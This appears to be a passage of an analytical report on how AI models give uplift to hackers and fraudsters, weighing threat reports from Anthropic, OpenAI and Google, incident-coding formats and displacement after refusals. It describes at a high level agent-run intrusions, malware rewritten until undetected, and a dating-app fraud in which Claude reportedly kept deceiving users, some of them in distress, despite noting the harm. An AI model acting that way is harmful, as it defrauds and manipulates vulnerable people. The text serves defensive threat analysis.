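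### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that more actors are using AI in riskier ways, but they concede that better detection may have contributed.

Even if the population of misusers had not changed, better detection could explain the whole rise if riskier accounts became about 2.5 times as likely, relative to low-risk ones, to be caught and documented. The ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts rose by that factor, from 0.50 in the first half (33.5 to 66.5) to 1.28 in the second (56.1 to 43.9).

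Suppose there are 1,000 misusers in each half-year, 335 of them riskier and 665 low-risk.

| | Riskier accounts documented | Low-risk accounts documented | Riskier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 67 of 335 (20%) | 133 of 665 (20%) | 33.5% |
| Second half, with better detection of serious cases | 170 of 335 (51%) | 133 of 665 (20%) | 56.1% |
| Second half, with less time for minor cases | 67 of 335 (20%) | 52 of 665 (8%) | 56.3% |

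In the last row, Anthropic's investigators write up fewer minor cases in detail than before, but its detection hasn't improved. The study could include only accounts documented in enough detail.

The change is large for a single year but not implausible. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, a group of spies using its product, in mid-September 2025, around the middle of the study, and probably looked harder for similar accounts afterwards. There may also have been more of these accounts to find. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.

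The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence against investigators just writing longer summaries. Looking up user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools fell 12% and phishing 8.6%. Guru and colleagues see this shift as evidence that users were moving into live operations. But these figures come from the same accounts as the study's other results, so any bias towards catching intruders who were already inside a network would have produced them too.

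Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary has warned about this kind of mistake in general. In the abstract of a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, he argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that "the vagaries of visibility" are one reason their methods seem to change. His argument is a good reason not to assume that attackers have changed their behavior whenever investigators see something different, but it doesn't refute the trend in Anthropic's data, since hackers have only recently had AI agents to use.

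The dividing line between low and medium risk also matters because it fell near the middle of the scores, where a small change can move many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would be enough to increase the share of accounts at medium risk or higher from 33.5% to 56.1%. Saying that the majority are now medium risk or higher makes the change sound more dramatic than saying that the average score rose by 6 points.

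A rise in the share of dangerous users doesn't show that their number is growing, either. The share would also rise if low-risk users left for other models and the riskier ones stayed. Guru and colleagues' headline describes this finding as growth in the number of actors, but a selected sample can't establish that.

Anthropic could settle much of this from its own records. It could run its detection rules from early 2025 on activity from early 2026, select accounts by the same standard of detail, and check whether the share of riskier accounts still rises. If it did, that would be strong evidence of a real change among Claude's users. Anthropic could also publish how many accounts it banned in each half and how many of those had enough detail to include.

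Evidence from elsewhere does not yet replace such a test. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Anthropic's choice of accounts doesn't affect that figure, but attackers can also exploit flaws without AI, so it supports the trend only indirectly.

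The uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. Blocking ransomware development makes sense whether 33% or 56% of the accounts are risky. Mishcon de Reya also advises organisations to stop assuming that unskilled attackers pose little risk. The FortiGate case supports that advice, but the advice is more urgent if such attackers are becoming more common, and we can't tell from the 22.6-point rise whether they are.

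### One company's view of its own users

The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated actors may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. This is plausible, though at least one sophisticated actor, GTG-1002, did use Claude.

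A provider may also see only part of a single operation. The FortiGate intruders divided their work between AI services, so each provider would have seen a different set of techniques, and none would have seen the whole attack. Someone with a low score in one company's records may have done the dangerous part elsewhere.

The study also treats each account as a separate actor, but one actor can have several accounts, as GTG-1002 did. If a group uses one account to write malware and another to work inside networks, it might appear as one low-risk user and one high-risk user. Counting accounts works for a provider that is closing them, but not for a government trying to estimate how many groups are attacking its networks.

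### Why orchestration has no ID

Every observation in the study fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues argue that the catalogue does not cover the behaviour that made GTG-1002 dangerous. It had no ID for an AI agent choosing its own next step or running an attack from one stage to the next.

MITRE's record of the campaign illustrates the gap. MITRE writes in the introduction that agents carried out operations "with minimal human involvement", but the techniques listed below it are ordinary: scanning, finding accounts, testing stolen passwords, and copying databases. The entry for AI is a sub-technique of "Obtain Capabilities", and it records only that the group got access to Claude Code. A defender who searched ATT&CK for that sub-technique would find GTG-1002 listed alongside groups that had only obtained a chatbot.

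MITRE's rules partly explain this. Its *Contribute* page says that MITRE accepts only behaviour that real attackers have used, and rejects anything an existing technique already covers. Orchestration now meets the first requirement. Besides Anthropic's evidence, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on dealing with intruders who use agent frameworks. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a network scan run by an agent is still a network scan, which already has an ATT&CK ID.

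Orchestration is hard to place in ATT&CK because it describes how an attacker's actions are connected and who chooses them. ATT&CK lists each technique under the aim it serves, but an attacker can let an agent run the attack in pursuit of any aim. Guru and colleagues therefore propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic has been discussing the matter with MITRE.

MITRE added several AI-related techniques in 2026, but they cover other things. The April additions include asking public AI services for information about a target and generating content such as fake documents and voices, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in version 20. That version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

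*Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to the new version, marks several of the additions. Two are forms of *prompt injection*, which means feeding an AI system instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. Another is "Anti-Automation Evasion". Under the tactics from reconnaissance to defence impairment, the guide marks no addition for an agent that runs an attack. Those tactics include execution, where such an entry would fit most naturally, so orchestration still appears to have no ID of its own.

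Two related MITRE projects don't quite fill the gap. ATLAS is a separate catalogue of attacks that target AI systems, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has been building exercises for it, such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The Center's *Blog Posts* describe the other project, Attack Flow, as a way to turn evidence from an incident into connected flows. These can show that one step led to another, but an investigator would still need to note whether a person, a script or a model had made each choice.

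That note would be useful even without an official ID. An agent can try another way into a system within seconds, so a company whose staff review alerts every morning might have to change its routine, even if every technique on the list is familiar.

### What STIX and VERIS record

Other formats already cover some of what ATT&CK leaves out. STIX, a standard for exchanging information about threats that the standards body OASIS maintains, includes a scale for an attacker's skill. The current edition is *STIX Version 2.1* (2021). In the earlier version 2.0, section *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* lists seven levels: none (a complete novice), minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic (someone who can tamper with supply chains to plant weaknesses in other people's products).

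STIX records an attacker's resources separately from their skill, because a skilled attacker may have very little money and an unskilled one may have a crime ring's backing. This is more precise than using "sophistication" for both, as is done here. Separating the two also helps with judging substitution, since a group with money but little skill could have hired people to do the work the model did.

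An analyst using the scale still has to decide whether to grade the attacker with or without AI. Recording both grades would be better. If the FortiGate intruders were "minimal" on their own but looked "advanced" from their tools, the gap would roughly indicate how much AI had contributed. The analyst would need evidence like AWS's to assign the grade without AI.

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a format for describing what happened to a victim. Verizon uses it for its annual report on data breaches. In Verizon's *How to read this report*, the *actor* is whoever was behind the event and the *action* is what they did. The *asset* is the thing affected, such as a server, and the *attribute* is how it was affected. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* lists three attributes: confidentiality, if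 someone saw data they shouldn't have; integrity, if someone changed it; and availability, if its owners could no longer use it.

Take a novice who uses an AI agent to break into a shop's server and copy its customer records:

| Format | What an analyst would enter |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK | IDs for exploiting a public-facing server and copying a database |
| STIX | Skill: none or minimal; resources: one person |
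| VERIS | An outsider; hacking; a server; loss of confidentiality |

An insurer or a regulator would start with the VERIS entry, because it records what the shop lost. A defender would look at the ATT&CK entry for ways to detect the next attempt. A developer deciding whom to trust with a capable model would care about the STIX entry, since it shows that a novice succeeded. All three entries would be the same if the novice had followed a tutorial instead of using an agent, so the analyst would have to add fields for the AI's role and for what the novice would probably have used without it.

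VERIS also accepts "unknown" in nearly all its required fields, an option that a yes-or-no field for AI involvement lacks. *Getting Started with VERIS* gives an example of a valid record in which the actor, action, asset and attribute are all unknown.

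## Hackers of different skill who ran similar operations in 2026

Grading an attacker's skill both with and without AI would help most with cases like those in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Over the preceding months, a lone hacktivist (a hacker with political aims), a group that included two undergraduates, and a suspected Russian espionage team each used Claude against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". That conclusion depends on how skilled the attackers were without Claude, but Anthropic has much better evidence of what they did with it.

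### Three operations with similar methods

GTG-50029, a French speaker working alone, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The actor ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which let a program use an AI service and bill the key's owner. AI agents looked for ways into each target, reviewed code and checked findings from several models. The actor also used Claude to write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The attack worked on at least four sites.

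The actor broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor records. About 140,000 records from one campaign platform included people's political opinions. The actor then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. They had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network devices, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another 13 agents collected public material about foreign militaries and governments on a schedule. The group broke into an education technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.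 The people in the group mostly built the tools, read the results and stepped in during break-ins.

The third operation, GTG-20006, targeted Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone makers. Anthropic considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operation's agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Claude also set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

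All three actors had Claude do much of the searching, programming and sorting, but chose the targets themselves. The hacktivist let agents work on several victims for hours or days with little supervision, while a person in the Russian operation made each targeting decision. Less supervision didn't mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic describes.

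### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic tries to judge uplift by its effect on an operation's speed, scale and depth. Speed is the easiest to observe. In another case in the report, members of the extortion gang ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale is the number of victims or amount of data one operation can handle. The hacktivist, for example, had 42 targets. Depth is vaguer, because Anthropic uses the word for both how far attackers can reach into a target's systems and how much specialist knowledge they can draw on.

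Each of these is a comparison, so it needs a figure for the same actor without AI. Three hours is only a gain in speed if the gang used to take longer. Anthropic's main comparison is that even a year earlier, such campaigns in general would have required "many skilled operators and specialist knowledge". Its investigators are well placed to judge what a campaign would have needed, but that doesn't establish what these particular people would have done without AI. The cases offer different amounts of evidence about that.

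| Actor | Evidence of ability without AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | The earlier record of Midnight Blizzard, if the link is right | How long the group used to take to rewrite detected malware |
| GTG-10007 | One student's security internship and job interviews | How many flaws the group found before using Claude |
| GTG-50029 | Almost none | Any earlier hacking or programming by the same person |

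The Russian case has the best evidence, which suggests that Claude substituted for work the group could already do. The American and British governments attribute the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 to the same group, and no chatbot could have run much of an attack then. Spies have always had to replace malware once defenders learned to recognise it, so Claude mainly saved this group time. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace malware faster than defenders can respond.

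One of the students had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two undergraduates running the search for flaws, whereas Anthropic identifies them as two of several operators. Entering "students" under skill would therefore probably grade this group too low. The dozen possible flaws also need careful assessment, because an attacker can't use a suspected flaw until someone shows that it works.

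The hacktivist matters most to Anthropic's argument, but there is hardly any evidence of what this person could do without Claude. "Hacktivist" describes a motive, and a professional programmer can have political aims. The custom tools could have come from a skilled person who used Claude to save time, or from a beginner who relied on it for nearly everything. Anthropic warns investigators that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. By the same reasoning, an advanced operation by one person isn't evidence that the person was unskilled.

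### Where the FortiGate intruders got stuck

The best evidence of an unskilled actor comes from the FortiGate campaign, because the intruders wrote down what went wrong. Their AI services gave them detailed plans, with an estimated time and chance of success for each step, and AWS found the commands technically accurate. But the intruders ran into trouble when a victim's network didn't match the plan. They noted that the owners had already patched some services and closed some connections, and that some attacks were meant for a different version of the operating system. They described one victim's main systems as "well-protected".

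Those failures show what the intruders could do with AI in early 2026, so they are only indirect evidence of what the intruders could have done without it. But each time a plan failed, the intruders had to improvise and couldn't, so they probably couldn't have written the campaign's many custom tools without AI.

In Anthropic's terms, the campaign was large in scale but had little depth. AWS rates what the intruders did after getting in as shallow, although they copied complete password databases from several organisations' networks and targeted the servers that held backups. Criminals often target backups before a ransomware attack, because a victim without them is more likely to pay.

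A few months later, the hacktivist got a broken attack to work, which the FortiGate intruders couldn't do, with Claude's help. The hacktivist may have been more skilled, had a better model, or used agents that could run the code and read the errors. Knowing what stopped the hacktivist at up to 28 other targets would help distinguish these explanations.

If the models made the difference, the limit AWS found is disappearing. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee describes agents that "autonomously explore multiple attack paths, troubleshoot errors", and reach their goals in seconds or minutes. A company deciding who may use such an agent should therefore be careful with evidence from February. The FortiGate intruders' lack of skill protected some of their victims, but fewer would be protected if an unskilled intruder had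 an agent that could troubleshoot. Patches and closed connections should remain more effective, because they remove easy ways in no matter who is looking for them.

### Counting attacks with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split uplift up in a way that is easier to calculate. *Efficacy uplift* is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. *Target uplift* is the ability to go after larger, richer or better defended victims, and has no simple formula. *Volume uplift* is the growth in the number of attacks:

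volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

Suppose that without AI there are ten attackers who each make two attempts a year. AI could triple the total in quite different ways.

| | Actors | Attempts each | Total attempts | Volume uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2 | 20 | |
| The same people do more | 10 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
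| More people take part | 30 | 2 | 60 | 3 |

A provider should care which of these happened, though a defender with 60 attacks to stop may not, because it affects how many attempts the provider can stop by closing accounts. If the original ten people are making all 60 attempts, closing their ten accounts could stop all of them, as long as the attackers have nowhere else to go. If 20 newcomers have joined, closing those ten accounts stops only 20 attempts.

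Newcomers may also succeed less often. If the original attackers make 20 attempts a year and one in ten succeeds, tripling their attempts raises their successes from two a year to six. If newcomers make the 40 extra attempts instead and succeed one time in 20, they add two successes, for a total of four. Volume uplift is 3 in both cases, but successful attacks triple in the first and double in the second.

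Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that in October 2026 hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared within days of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Anyone who counted these programs as attacks would conclude that AI had greatly increased the volume of attacks, and would overestimate the danger.

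The formula describes a population and may not work for one person. If the hacktivist would have attacked six organisations without AI, the 42 targets represent a sevenfold increase, but if the hacktivist would have attacked 21, the increase is twofold. If the hacktivist wouldn't have tried at all, the calculation divides by zero. Someone who became able to attack because of AI can be counted as an additional actor, but has no earlier rate to compare with.

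Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine kinds of attack. The models available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. But the researchers found no consistent pattern of AI helping less skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. Changes in the number of attempts per attacker were never the main reason the estimated risk changed, partly because attackers who make more attempts also risk more attention from the police.

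These results are only a rough guide. Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts made them for all nine. Data on attacks without AI were also poor, because attackers seldom reveal their numbers or how often they fail, and victims often don't disclose attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

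One of Murray and colleagues' results looks doubtful after the Russian case. They estimated that access to AI lowered the risk of espionage by the most capable state hackers, because small decreases in several factors combined into a large one. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder such hackers, and Murray and colleagues suspect that the way these experts stated their uncertainty exaggerated the decrease. GTG-20006 built AI into nearly every part of its work and still stole a great deal. Its success shows that a capable group can overcome such difficulties, though a single case can't establish the average effect on elite hackers.

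### New techniques and newly able actors

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), published a year before Anthropic's report, OpenAI seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It reported "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. The attackers it had banned were adding ChatGPT to work they already did. One Chinese-language group used it to write phishing emails and fix its tools, which OpenAI described as a search for "incremental efficiency".

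OpenAI asked whether AI had produced anything new, while Anthropic asked who could now use what already existed. The two questions can have different answers, as the four possible combinations show.

| | The actor could do it without AI | The actor could not do it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known technique | Russian spies rewrite detected malware faster | A novice gets working versions of ordinary hacking tools |
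| New technique | An expert team invents a method sooner | A novice gets a method that nobody has used before |

None of OpenAI's 2025 cases fell in the bottom row. Anthropic's claim is about the top right cell, where the FortiGate intruders probably belong. Like OpenAI, Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. An attacker can still become far more dangerous by learning techniques that other criminals have used for years.

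OpenAI's test was poorly suited to detecting this kind of change. OpenAI asked whether its models had given one group of malware developers anything the group couldn't have got from public sources. But a novice may find a manual for a hacking tool and still be unable to follow it. A model that does the work for that novice provides uplift even if every fact it uses is public.

The answer may also have changed between the two reports because agents can remove some of the need for skill. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, so the malware developers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. This required knowing which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Many of the requests also needed a deep knowledge of Windows, which suggests that these users weren't beginners. An agent can plan, assemble and test the pieces for its user.

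The 2026 cases include several new software flaws, but a new flaw is different from a new technique. Breaking into a website through a flaw in its software is an old technique with a long-standing ATT&CK ID, even when the flaw is new, as in the hacktivist's attack on WordPress. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google also announced its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop.

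These cases would probably fail OpenAI's 2025 test, because a model that produces an attack on an undocumented flaw gives the user something they couldn't have found in public sources. It's unclear how much Claude contributed in the WordPress case, since Anthropic reports that Claude helped develop and debug the attack but doesn't say who found the flaw. "No novel offensive capabilities" may therefore be out of date while "no new tactics" is still true.

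The difference affects what defenders should do on the day of an attack. An organisation can block an old technique aimed at an old flaw by installing the fix. If the flaw is new, there is no fix, and the organisation has to rely on noticing the intruder or limiting what they can reach. A record with only one box for "novel" would not show which situation the defenders faced.

### Google's evidence from attackers' servers

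Google's November 2026 report is a useful check on both companies because Google makes a rival model and some of the report's evidence comes from an attacker's server instead of a chatbot's logs. Google also sells protection against AI-run attacks, so it has its own reasons to stress the danger.

Google's analysts found a system they call exploit_agent, which combines commercial models with models running on the attacker's own machines. According to Otto, it compares the code of widely used software before and after each security fix, works out what the fix was for, writes an exploit and launches it. The server held data pointing to French media, entertainment and education websites, and the code's comments were in Russian.

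This supports the view that AI is changing the speed of attacks more than the techniques. Attackers have long studied security fixes to find flaws in the old version, then used those flaws against organisations that are slow to install the fixes. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that the attacks don't use "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale".

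Attackers are also using more new flaws. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI could well explain much of that rise, but the count doesn't show how the attackers found each flaw.

According to Google's analyst Vanderlee in Information Age, the attacker used exploit_agent to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. The headlines went further, and Otto describes an attack without a human "at any stage of the intrusion". But someone still had to install the system and supply the keys for its AI models, and the French targets suggest that someone also chose whom to attack. The three operations in Anthropic's report divided the work between people and AI in much the same way.

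Google's evidence is weaker on who can now carry out such attacks. It has not named the group behind exploit_agent, and the Russian comments don't show how skilled the group is. Google does describe the barrier to entry as low, and it has seen attackers use PentAGI, a free agent framework that Anthropic also found in use. Free software makes it plausible that less skilled people are joining in, but its use isn't proof of this because skilled people use free software too.

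Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that small criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist to do. Costello also thinks states still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that the main difference between state and criminal hackers is now their intent.

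Anthropic's own cases give Costello some support. GTG-20006 went after Ukrainian officials and drone makers by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirecting guests' connections and combining the hotels' guest records with data from the guests' own devices. Claude could help with each step, but the group also had to know whom to look for and have a use for what it found. The hacktivist may have had equally good software without an intelligence service's knowledge of its targets. Someone protecting a foreign ministry should prepare differently for the Russian group than for the hacktivist, even if their tools look the same in a log.

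## A dating-app fraud and an influence operator who changed models

Investigators could rarely tell what the hackers in these cases would have used if they had lost access to Claude. Two cases that don't involve hacking offer better evidence. In one, a company used AI models and paid workers side by side for much the same work. In the other, a model refused to help plan a propaganda campaign, and the campaign went ahead anyway.

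### 2.36 million messages in two weeks

GTG-15001 is Anthropic's label for a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages.

Users had a message quota and had to buy more messages with in-app coins, so the studio earned money by keeping conversations going. It instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other parts of its software generated fake likes and profile visitors and tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

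About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio paid these people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude couldn't do. When they chatted, a small model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. A user who asked for a video call as a precaution could get one, and might conclude that everyone else on the app was real too.

In the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character almost every time. In a few, it noted the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had mentioned a serious illness or were in acute distress, but continued anyway. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing inside a conversation showed that the user was being deceived into paying. A safeguard that checks one conversation at a time would struggle to catch this kind of fraud, because detecting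 it requires looking at the whole network of accounts or at the apps.

### How many workers the messages would have needed

If a worker sent 60 messages an hour, eight hours a day, for all 14 days, they would send 6,720 messages (60 × 8 × 14). At that rate, 2.36 million messages would take about 350 workers. The hourly rate is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

| Messages per worker per hour | Messages per worker in 14 days | Workers needed |
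|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,360 | 702 |
| 60 | 6,720 | 351 |
| 120 | 13,440 | 176 |
| 240 | 26,880 | 88 |

The last row, one message every 15 seconds, may be closest to the pace the studio's own workers could keep by tapping suggested replies. If so, replacing Claude would have taken about 90 people with a weaker model, rather than 350 people typing.

The calculation also assumes that the studio would have sent as many messages if it had to pay people to write them. The total works out at up to 94 messages for each person contacted, and a manager paying wages would probably have told staff to stop chatting with users who never bought coins. The figure of 350 is therefore an estimate of how many people it would take to match Claude's output, and a similar fraud could have run with fewer.

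### When a saving becomes uplift

Replacing 350 workers with Claude is substitution if the studio could have hired them, and uplift if it couldn't. The studio might not have been able to afford them. At an assumed wage of $20 a day, they would have cost $98,000 for the two weeks, or about $4 for each of the 25,000 people contacted. If those people spent an average of $10 each, the studio could have paid the workers and still made a profit, so Claude only made the fraud more profitable. If they spent an average of $1 each, the fraud would have lost money at any size with human staff, so Claude made it possible.

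The other obstacle is finding and managing the staff. A studio able to manage only 100 workers could have sent 672,000 messages, enough for about 7,100 people at the same rate. Claude's work on those 7,100 would be substitution and its work on the other 17,900 would be uplift, even though the conversations were much the same.

Anthropic doesn't report what the studio earned, so the first obstacle is hard to judge. The second, a shortage of workers, is unlikely to be the main one Claude overcame. If the ratio of three AI personas to one real person held across the whole network, the studio had recruited around 1,600 people. They did piecework, and some may have worked only a few minutes a day, but a company that can recruit that many people could probably have found 350.

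Other criminals do have the staff for this kind of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men, and human "mentors" using ChatGPT then pressed them for larger and larger payments. The network had separate departments for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff. In one letter, the network demanded 20.5 million rupiah, more than $1,000, from a victim.

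When one victim can pay that much, wages are a small part of the costs, and AI mostly saves money. A fraud that earns a few dollars each from thousands of people is much more sensitive to the cost of each message. Saving labour is most likely to amount to uplift in this second kind of fraud, and an investigator who looks only at large individual losses could miss it.

### What happened after ChatGPT refused

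OpenAI's report, published in February 2026, also describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

The user's six-part plan was to spread negative comments about Takaichi, attack her views on immigration, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct resentment at American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

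ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and memes on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. The posts had begun in late October, and OpenAI's models didn't appear to have made any of them.

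It is less clear what the operators used instead. Four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account were labelled as AI-generated, so the operators probably used an image generator, but OpenAI doesn't identify it. In a separate report, the user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this claim, which was about the wider programme of harassment and propaganda that the user called "cyber special operations" rather than the Takaichi campaign in particular.

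The operators therefore probably had other models available, but there is no direct evidence that they used one for the task ChatGPT had refused. They may not have needed another model. The user's request already set out all six parts of the plan, and according to another report the user asked ChatGPT to help draft, the province had 300 operators, so a colleague could easily have finished the job. An analyst coding this case should record that the operation continued without ChatGPT, and enter "unknown" for what replaced it.

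The refusal delayed the operators by two weeks at most. Their reach, which the Breakout Scale grades, was tiny. No video that OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The refusal doesn't explain this, because the unit's posts usually drew little attention. By the user's own count, the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments.

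OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user came back and told ChatGPT about it. Usually a provider sees nothing after a refusal, and the user could have given up, hired someone or opened an account elsewhere. Refusals with known consequences are therefore a poor sample of all refusals.

### How often blocked offenders move elsewhere

Criminologists have studied a similar problem for decades. If a town puts better locks on one street, burglars may move to the next street, which researchers call *displacement*. They may also avoid the next street, perhaps because they think it has new locks too, which is called *diffusion of benefits*.

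The best-known review of the evidence, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding to commit. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that advises police. Displacement showed up in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

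The results varied by type of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives these figures:

| What offenders changed | How often checks found it |
|---|---|
| The time | 36% |
| The target | 33% |
| The type of offence | 26% |
| The place | 23% |
| The method | 22% |

Changing to another AI model is closest to changing the method. The 22% is the share of checks in which reviewers saw signs consistent with a change of method, not the share of blocked offenders who changed method. In each of those cases, most offenders might have switched, or only a few. The centre recommends treating the figures as a general guide.

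The research is good evidence that displacement doesn't always happen, but a poor basis for estimating how often it happens with AI, because changing models is much easier than changing neighbourhoods. A burglar in an unfamiliar area has to learn which houses are empty and where the police patrol, while a fraudster may only have to change a line of code. GTG-15001 was already using models from several companies.

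Even so, a few people giving up can make a large difference to how much harm a refusal prevents. In the earlier example of one attack, the expected harm is 30 with the provider's model, 25 with the best alternative and 10 with no AI. A refusal prevents only 5 if everyone it stops switches to the alternative. Suppose instead that of 100 such actors, 60 switch, 20 carry on without AI and 20 abandon the attack. The average expected harm is then 0.6 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 17, so refusing prevents 13 per actor.

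The Takaichi operators were probably among the more persistent misusers, since planning such campaigns was apparently their job. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware on a whim may well give up after a refusal, and is much less likely to appear in a published case. Companies could better estimate how often people switch services by checking how many of the actors they ban turn up on each other's, though this would miss anyone who moved to a downloaded model.

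### How long a refusal can keep an ability out of reach

A downloaded open-weight model has no account for a company to close, so it is the natural fallback for someone every company has turned away. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long refusals can keep a given ability from an actor.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models at about three months in early December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score of a closed model that was by then 93 days old. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

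Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That matters for measuring technical progress but much less for measuring denial, because outsiders couldn't have misused a private model.

Other estimates are mostly longer, especially for hacking. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026 and put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on those with private data and four to six months on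 public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for an unfamiliar task.

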